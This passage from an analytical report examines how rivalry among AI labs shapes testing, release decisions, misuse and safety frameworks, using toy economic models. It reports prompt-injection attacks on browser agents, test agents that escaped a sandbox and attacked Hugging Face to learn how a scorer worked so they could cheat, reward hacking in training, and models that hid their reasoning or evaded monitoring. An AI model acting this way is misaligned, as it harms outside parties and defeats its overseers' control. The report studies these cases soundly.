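| Yes | Its own | 2 | 6.4% |
| No | Everyone's | 14 | 0.4% |
| Yes | Everyone's | 9 | 1.3% |

Having a rival triples the risk here. But a developer with a rival would test for nine weeks if it had to pay for all the harm, longer than a monopolist that paid only for its own losses. That result depends on outsiders bearing most of the harm. If they stood to lose $1 billion instead of $4 billion, the developer with a rival would test for only five weeks, even if it paid for all the harm.

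The example also assumes that the developer keeps losing customers for as long as it waits. If the first developer to launch took the whole reward, the others would then have no more reason to hurry.

A lab may also hurry because it distrusts its rivals. Fortune's (2026) report on an Anthropic researcher's resignation describes the theory that a lab must beat its competitors because none of them would act as responsibly. Several labs can believe this at once, although at most one of them can be right. Each will see some danger in delaying, because delay helps a company it considers less careful to win.

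### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one index. In July 2026 it looked at how long each leading model had stayed at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. These 17 models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

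Companies hold the lead for longer than their individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days. The margin between models can also be far smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0.

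Delaying a release for an extra month of testing would use up more than half of a seven-week lead, but a lead that short may not be worth much. GPT-5.5 Pro was in first place when Epoch's count ended in June, yet Anthropic earned far more than OpenAI in the following quarter. Customers evidently care about things other than the top score, such as how well a model does their particular work.

Developers also face competition from rivals that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, or six months on a stricter test. The real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed the American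 frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

A developer that delays a release by a month therefore seems to lose a sixth to a quarter of the time before a free model catches up. The loss may be smaller in practice. NDTV reports that US labs have accused Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones. If this is true, a later American release would also delay the Chinese models.

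The case for hurrying would be stronger if a small lead could grow into a permanent one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models this for two economic blocs. The leader is ahead in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses it. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that, left alone, the lead in quality would shrink at a rate a and the lead in use at a rate b. But wider use also improves quality, with strength β, and better quality widens use, with strength ρ. The lead then grows if

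β × ρ > a × b.

If both leads would shrink by 20% a year, a × b is 0.04. The follower catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but the leader pulls away if both are 0.3, which gives 0.09. The possibility of pulling away is the best argument for releasing an agent early, because a few extra months of use could give a developer an advantage that lasts for years.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. The follower caught up in about 20% of them, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in runs where it was already growing. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

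These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. In more than 60% of the runs, a lead in AI quality was assumed to be self-reinforcing, for example because AI speeds up AI research, and in this model that is enough to make a gap grow. The model also leaves out accidents and loss of control, and blocs can differ from companies in many ways.

In 96% of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, AI progress sped up further AI progress. Almost all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two came from the feedback loop between use and quality alone. Data from early customers therefore seems a weak basis for a lasting lead. Faster AI research is a stronger basis, and a lab can speed up its research by using a model in-house without releasing it.

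### When a rival moves first

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it immediately ranked first on Epoch's index. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red surge" to improve ChatGPT. Axios' *AI+* (2025) attributed the alert to pressure from Google, ChatGPT's users and Wall Street. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

Competition clearly helped cause the alert, but it is much less clear that it caused the release. Ten days is too short to train a model like GPT-5.2, so the alert could have affected only the last stages of work and the launch date. According to press accounts of Altman's memo, the alert also delayed work on agents for shopping and health, because OpenAI wanted staff to concentrate on the chatbot.

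A rival had a more direct effect in September 2026, when OpenAI said that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI began the attempt after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one. On this account, an unconfirmed rumour about a competitor was enough to prompt the work. But this was a research project, and OpenAI didn't release an agent to customers in response.

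Other episodes show only that companies were moving at the same time. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with a finished model can time its launch to draw attention away from a rival without testing the model any less. Anthropic's new versions also responded to customer complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals, though customers can press harder for such changes when they can switch to another developer.

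Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV. NDTV puts the American total at 10 to 12 or more, including variants of existing models. Without comparable counts for earlier months, these figures can't show that releases sped up, let alone that one country's releases caused the other's.

Some developers take precautions even when releases are frequent. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model in stages after security reviews and that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

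In August OpenAI had gone further and paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma can't fully explain how the labs behaved, because in that game a firm never slows down while its rival carries on. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI always said it would release the model eventually.

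### Agents on the open web

Browser and computer-use agents are the clearest example of developers launching a product with a known weakness. They read web pages, click, type and fill in forms for a user, often while logged in to the user's accounts.

The weakness is called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the rest. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a page, an email or a document, and the agent may follow it. A chatbot might then give a strange answer, but an agent that can open the user's email and send messages could give away private information. Ordinary security software offers limited protection because the agent is using access that its user gave it.

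The developers knew about the problem. When Anthropic launched computer use as a public test in October 2024, it warned that Claude sometimes followed commands in the material it was reading, even against the user's wishes. Within days, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, showed that a web page could get the agent to download and run malware.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, followed in August 2025, starting with 1,000 subscribers. In the company's tests, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without its new defences and 11.2% with them. In October OpenAI launched its Atlas browser for Mac users worldwide, with the agent available to paying customers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection at the time as a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Security researchers soon got Atlas to follow instructions hidden in a Google document.

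Perplexity, a search company, launched its Comet browser in July 2025. In August Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over a user's email address and a one-time login code. Brave had a reason to look for faults in Comet, but it described the attack in enough detail for others to check.

These launches came close together, and Microsoft announced similar features for its Edge browser two days after Atlas appeared. The timing fits a race, but it also fits several companies' models becoming good enough to operate a browser at about the same time. The companies were competing, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them cut its testing short because of another, so competition is only a possible cause. Anthropic and OpenAI faced much the same rivals, yet Anthropic started with 1,000 people and OpenAI with all the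 users of an operating system.

More testing might not have helped much either. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In the example at the start of this section, each week of testing removed a fifth of the remaining risk. If it removed only a hundredth, the first week would save the developer only $1 million, so even a monopolist would release the agent at once. For such a fault, a careful developer would do better to limit what the agent can do, for instance by keeping it logged out of the user's accounts or making it ask before it sends anything. Competition could still matter, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask is harder to sell when a rival's agent doesn't.

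Astra had a different known weakness when OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), it was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what an agent was doing. OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, but it did not delay the release until it could monitor Astra as well as it could monitor earlier models. Rivalry may explain that choice, but so may customer demand or the coming share sale.

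### In use before release

Internal deployment is another kind of early use, in which a company uses a model it built before releasing it publicly or without ever doing so. It has no launch date by which testers must be ready. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and producing data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release the model and said that it routinely trains experimental versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

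*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with these discussions, said that the models were hard to control in internal tests and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

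Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say what share of employees agree with them. Some staff told her they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, but their fears do not show that executives have already decided to do so. The two companies have so far withheld these models, which is evidence against the idea that competition always forces a release.

A model can put the public at risk even if its developer does not release it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

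Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs often run without important protections and "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't name any. OpenAI said that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to July's attack on Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said that Claude was running without the monitoring used on public versions when it broke into three companies' systems during tests.

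A lab can have a good reason to switch off safeguards in a test, because testers can't find out what a model is capable of if it refuses every dangerous request. The fault was running the test without a reliable barrier between the agents and the internet, which could have been a simple mistake as easily as a result of haste. Chan also thinks the tests labs publish may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. If so, a customer who reads a launch report learns little about the risks the model posed in the months before launch.

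Here too, the companies were competing, but no account of these cases shows one putting a model to work internally because of a rival. The incentive to do so is still strong, because a model that speeds up research helps a lab in the race from its first day of internal use, even if the lab keeps it from customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can't respond to progress until they see it. Two labs could therefore both refuse to release their most dangerous agents and still race each other by using them in-house.

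## How agents are turned against others

A customer can use an agent to break into someone else's computers, a government can use one for war or surveillance, and an agent under test can attack another company without being told to. All of this happened in 2026, and competition between developers may have contributed to each in a different way.

### Customers who attack others

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group of hackers who were misusing its models (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's coding agent did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored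 the hackers.

Critics doubted this account because Anthropic published none of the traces, such as web domains or malware fingerprints, that other security teams normally use to check such claims. The 80–90% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how much the hackers could have done without AI. The hackers also did not necessarily break into all 30 targets.

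Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least eight organisations, design material from a drone supplier and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. This time Anthropic named the malware, and Microsoft had published its own report on one of the group's methods in July, so Anthropic's account is not the only evidence for the case.

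Criminals did similar things for money. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, they went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

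An earlier study by Anthropic covered 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic could study only the people it had caught, so the sample may leave out the most skilled attackers.

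Anthropic also said it had stopped attempts to use Claude for biological weapons research and to write software for missiles and armed drones, Financial Express reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen across the misuse cases. An attempt to get help with a weapon is much weaker evidence of harm than a stolen database, because the attempt doesn't show whether anyone came closer to building the weapon.

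Anthropic doesn't blame competition for this misuse, and criminals would misuse agents even if only one company made them. A rush to release the newest models can't explain much of it either. Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

Competition may have more effect on how strict a developer is with its customers. Suppose that stricter checks at one lab would stop 100 attacks a year, but that 70 of the attackers would switch to another lab's agent or an open-weight model. The public would suffer only 30 fewer attacks, and the lab would still lose any honest customers the checks drove away. If all the labs introduced the same checks, attackers would have fewer alternatives and honest customers would have less reason to leave.

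In one case, unlike the others, competition may have been the motive. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. If the accusation is true, these customers were rivals trying to catch up, and Anthropic was the direct victim. Attackers could also get hold of a copied model that lacks Claude's safeguards.

### The Pentagon and a supplier that said no

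In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's Claude became one of the few models available on classified networks. US forces used Claude during the Iran war and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

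Anthropic then disagreed with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 it refused to drop these limits. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American firm.

In the same month, OpenAI announced a deal that effectively replaced Claude with ChatGPT on classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner SpaceX, for what it called "lawful operational use" (Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). By the end of August the Pentagon's general AI portal offered Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise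 genAI portal*).

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, with different results in court. In August a judge in California struck down one designation for violating the company's freedom of speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

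The government argued that people could die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this concern was reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to do so.

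There is good evidence that rivals weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that when one partner didn't want to work on the department's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers" (Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026)).

Suppose the military values Anthropic's AI model at 100 without limits and at 80 with Anthropic's limits. If Anthropic were the only supplier, the military would do better to accept the limits than to go without. If a rival offered a slightly weaker model without limits, worth 90, the military would do better to switch, but if that model were worth only 70, it would do better to stay with Anthropic and accept the limits. A refusal therefore fails only when a rival is willing to accept the buyer's terms and good enough to replace the firm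 that refused.

Replacing Claude evidently took time. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC. Two of the May agreements were with Nvidia and Reflection, which work on open-weight models. A military with an open-weight model depends much less on the developer's continued consent.

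How much Anthropic's rivals conceded is less clear. OpenAI says it obtained assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted. A person familiar with one of the May agreements told reporters that it required human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, but whether it got all the freedom it had asked for from the rivals depends on whether these terms add binding limits or only repeat existing law.

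In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found through a lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That would give suppliers a reason to compete on how seldom their models refuse. But the request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered, and a soldier may have good reasons to ask questions about weapons that an ordinary chatbot would decline to answer.

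Anthropic has not given way, although it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). No court has assessed that figure. A company that earned $17 billion in a quarter can afford such a refusal more easily than a small one. Part of the cost came from the government, a customer with legal powers, trying to stop other contractors from using Claude. That would have hurt Anthropic even if it had no rivals.

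### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and copied four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

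For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

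The agents already had a way to produce the answers the test asked for. In their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to notice that they had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool, so the attack was pointless even as a way of cheating. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's explanation is more convincing because it draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, though the researchers needed unreliable AI tools to read so much material.

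OpenAI identifies several causes. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Training had made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a program copied the hidden original instead, and the training system rewarded it for a perfect answer. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during the training runs that led to the attack. The company also says models must be able to work persistently for long periods to solve complex tasks. Any developer would want to sell agents that can do this, but one with close rivals has more to lose if its agents give up before theirs do.

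The strongest hint of haste is in the warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking tests; the staff on call advise that the tests can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system and shuts it down |
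| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding a serious break-in on its own network. It doesn't explain why it restarted so soon, but says the leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood the importance of the message board.

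A lab might continue its tests despite warnings because it is in a hurry or because its staff misjudge the risk. Suppose that stopping the tests for a week would prevent an incident that would cost the lab $200 million. As in the earlier example about testing, a week's delay costs the lab $5 million without a rival and $15 million with one. A lab without a rival should stop if it puts the risk of an incident above 2.5%, while a lab with a rival should stop only if it puts the risk above 7.5%. Competition therefore changes the decision when the staff's estimate falls between these figures. If they had misread the warnings and put the risk at 1%, they would have continued with or without a rival.

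OpenAI's account is at least as consistent with a misreading as with a calculated risk. But the company had little reason to accuse itself of racing, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training and how well the safeguards worked, so neither report can rule out competition. Messages among the staff who decided to resume the tests would be much better evidence.

The attack also happened during a safety test, whereas the usual story is of a company that skips them. The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. Haste could still have affected how closely the company watched the test. OpenAI already used software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff. By late August it had extended this monitoring to training and tests of its frontier models. It says the new system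 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the company could make the change in weeks, it could probably have made it before July, though it might have overlooked the need even without competitors.

### Mistakes at other developers

Anthropic at first took the attack as proof that its own approach was safer. It then found that Claude had broken into outside companies during tests. Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests, had accidentally left internet access on, according to Hindustan Times. Each firm may have relied on the other to check the configuration. Tight deadlines make such mistakes more likely, but the newspaper doesn't report one.

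In September, Anthropic disclosed another break-in and said its models had shown a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. The same month, a group of researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a popular software service in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The problem extends beyond one careless company. But without knowing how many agents each developer ran, or how openly each reported its failures, we cannot tell whether the labs under the most competitive pressure had the most incidents.

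### The same skills in defence

An agent that can find a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or the program's maker fix it. Even the Pentagon's Michael, who calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk, has described its Mythos model as good at finding and patching weaknesses. OpenAI now uses its own models to look for security flaws in its research systems.

Defenders can examine their own code and fix a flaw before outsiders know about it. But they have to protect every system they run, while an attacker needs only one way in. On 6 July OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw in its product that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Two days later the agents used a different flaw in the same software.

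The best evidence from 2026 that attackers are gaining comes from Anthropic's account of the Russian group. The group's agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware whenever the products could. Defenders used to make attacks harder by learning to recognise attackers' tools. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, in theory, replace those tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

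There are also signs that defence can work. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own. OpenAI tested the safeguards from its public products on records of the attack and found that they would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which is also encouraging, although it could have missed some.

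These cases don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Anthropic mostly sees attacks that use its own models, and when a defender fixes a flaw in time, there is no attack to count. Both companies also sell AI to defenders, so they benefit if customers think AI attacks are dangerous and that AI can stop them.

Early access to a powerful model helps defenders only if they get it before attackers do and act quickly. Suppose a new model reveals a flaw in thousands of systems, and each week their owners fix a tenth of those still exposed. After w weeks, the share still exposed is 0.9^w. A head start of seven weeks, the typical time that a leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, would leave 48% exposed. A head start of four months, roughly how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, would leave 17%. If the owners fixed half of the remaining systems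 each week, less than 1% would still be exposed after seven weeks.

Competition can shorten the head start that trusted defenders get when a lab limits its strongest hacking model to them. The limit stops protecting people once a rival sells an equally capable model to anyone. Epoch AI's figures measure general ability, so the gap in hacking skill could be longer or shorter. Rivals can also restrict access to their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do so after releasing it.

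## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have safety frameworks that let them consider a rival's weaker safeguards when deciding how strong their own must be.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

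Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests to check whether the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring of its users. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. The group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

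Rivals can already affect this ordinary process, because when the group judges the safeguards, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have reached the same threshold.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI also has an explicit exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

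Anthropic had a similar exception. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company promised to pause training a model that needed stronger protection against theft until that protection was ready. But it added in a footnote that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the think tank GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

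Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing protections against misuse in the first group. Of the industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

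- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

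Google compares its models with others as part of its normal assessment, so it has no separate exception. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff consider what safeguards other public models have when they decide whether a model that could be dangerous if misused is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", meaning that one more model would probably add little to the existing danger. In the February 2025 version, Google went further and said that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025.

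Meta's February 2025 framework includes a comparison with rivals in the threshold itself. A model counts as critical only if a threat could not come about without "this particular model". If a rival releases an equally capable model first, Meta's model might no longer qualify as critical, even though its capabilities have not changed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test.

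xAI also has a framework, which appears in the list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Williams and colleagues did not include xAI among the six companies they found comparing risk with competitors' models. The other two were Microsoft and Amazon. They wrote "at least six", so xAI's framework could still contain something similar.

The table compares the rules of the three companies that explain their reasoning most fully:

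| Framework | What triggers the rule | Who decides | What the company must disclose | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The change, and evidence that OpenAI is still more protective than the rival | None known |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's own | None known |
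| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk | The chief executive and a safety officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if this argument plays a major role | How rivals compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and efforts to get regulation | None known |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Google itself | The rule sets no separate notice | Hard for outsiders to tell |

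Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to tell the public if it used its exception, but Google could factor a rival's poor safeguards into an ordinary assessment without outsiders noticing. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

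These clauses are the most direct written evidence that developers expect rivals to affect their safeguards, since a company without rivals would have no use for them. They don't show that any developer has reduced its efforts on safety. Rivals can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Some developers may have copied the idea of these clauses without feeling much competitive pressure. OpenAI acknowledges borrowing other parts of its framework from Anthropic and Meta.

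### The case for looking at rivals

OpenAI argues that a careless rival can create so much danger that OpenAI's own safeguards do little to reduce it. If every attacker a lab turned away could switch to another lab's agent, stricter checks would inconvenience honest customers without protecting anyone. The argument is most convincing when anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous skill, because attackers can then switch easily and thieves gain little by stealing a similar model.

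This argument is much less convincing for accidents. If a lab's agents break into another company's computers during a test, the damage is just as great even if a rival's agents have done the same. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that the harm from chatbots that give bad health advice grows with the number of people who use them. They add that an attacker may be able to do more harm with two slightly different models than with either alone.

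Anthropic also worries about losing influence. It argues that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but any lab that considers itself careful can say the same. In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the danger, but it gave up almost any chance of winning the prize, so Anthropic is right that a lab can lose a lot by holding back.

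When Williams and colleagues wrote their brief, no company had cited lost business in its framework as a reason for making its safety rules depend on what rivals do. They think lost business may still be a reason, since safeguards take time and money. But a reputation for safety can attract customers.

### Three firms loosening in turn

Critics objected to OpenAI's clause when the company published it (Fortune, 2025). The main worry is that one firm's exception can trigger another's.

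Suppose that firms A, B and C sell similar agents, and that criminals try to misuse each agent 1,000 times a year. Each firm's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, so 300 succeed in total. Each firm has a rule that it may respond to a careless rival by loosening its safeguards, provided this raises the total by no more than a fifth. Then C breaks its rule and releases an agent whose safeguards stop only 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

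| Step | A stops | B stops | C stops | Successful attacks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 300 | |
| C breaks its rule | 90% | 90% | 70% | 500 | 67% |
| A loosens | 80% | 90% | 70% | 600 | 20% |
| B loosens | 80% | 80% | 70% | 700 | 17% |
| C loosens again | 80% | 80% | 60% | 800 | 14% |

C's original breach added 200 attacks, while the three later steps, all within the rules, together added 300. Each later step added 100 attacks to a larger total, so the percentage increase was smaller each time. If A had compared its 100 extra attacks with the original 300, the increase would have been a third, and A would have had to keep its safeguards.

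OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival would allow the moves by A and B, because both still stop more attacks than C. It would forbid C's second move only if C had the same requirement. Otherwise, A and B could follow C down to 70% and still be more careful than C, and the total would reach 1,000.

The example assumes that criminals don't switch between agents. If they all switched to C's agent as soon as it became the easiest to misuse, the later moves by A and B would cause no further harm. The total harm therefore depends on how many attackers would switch, which a firm would have to estimate before it loosened its safety rules.

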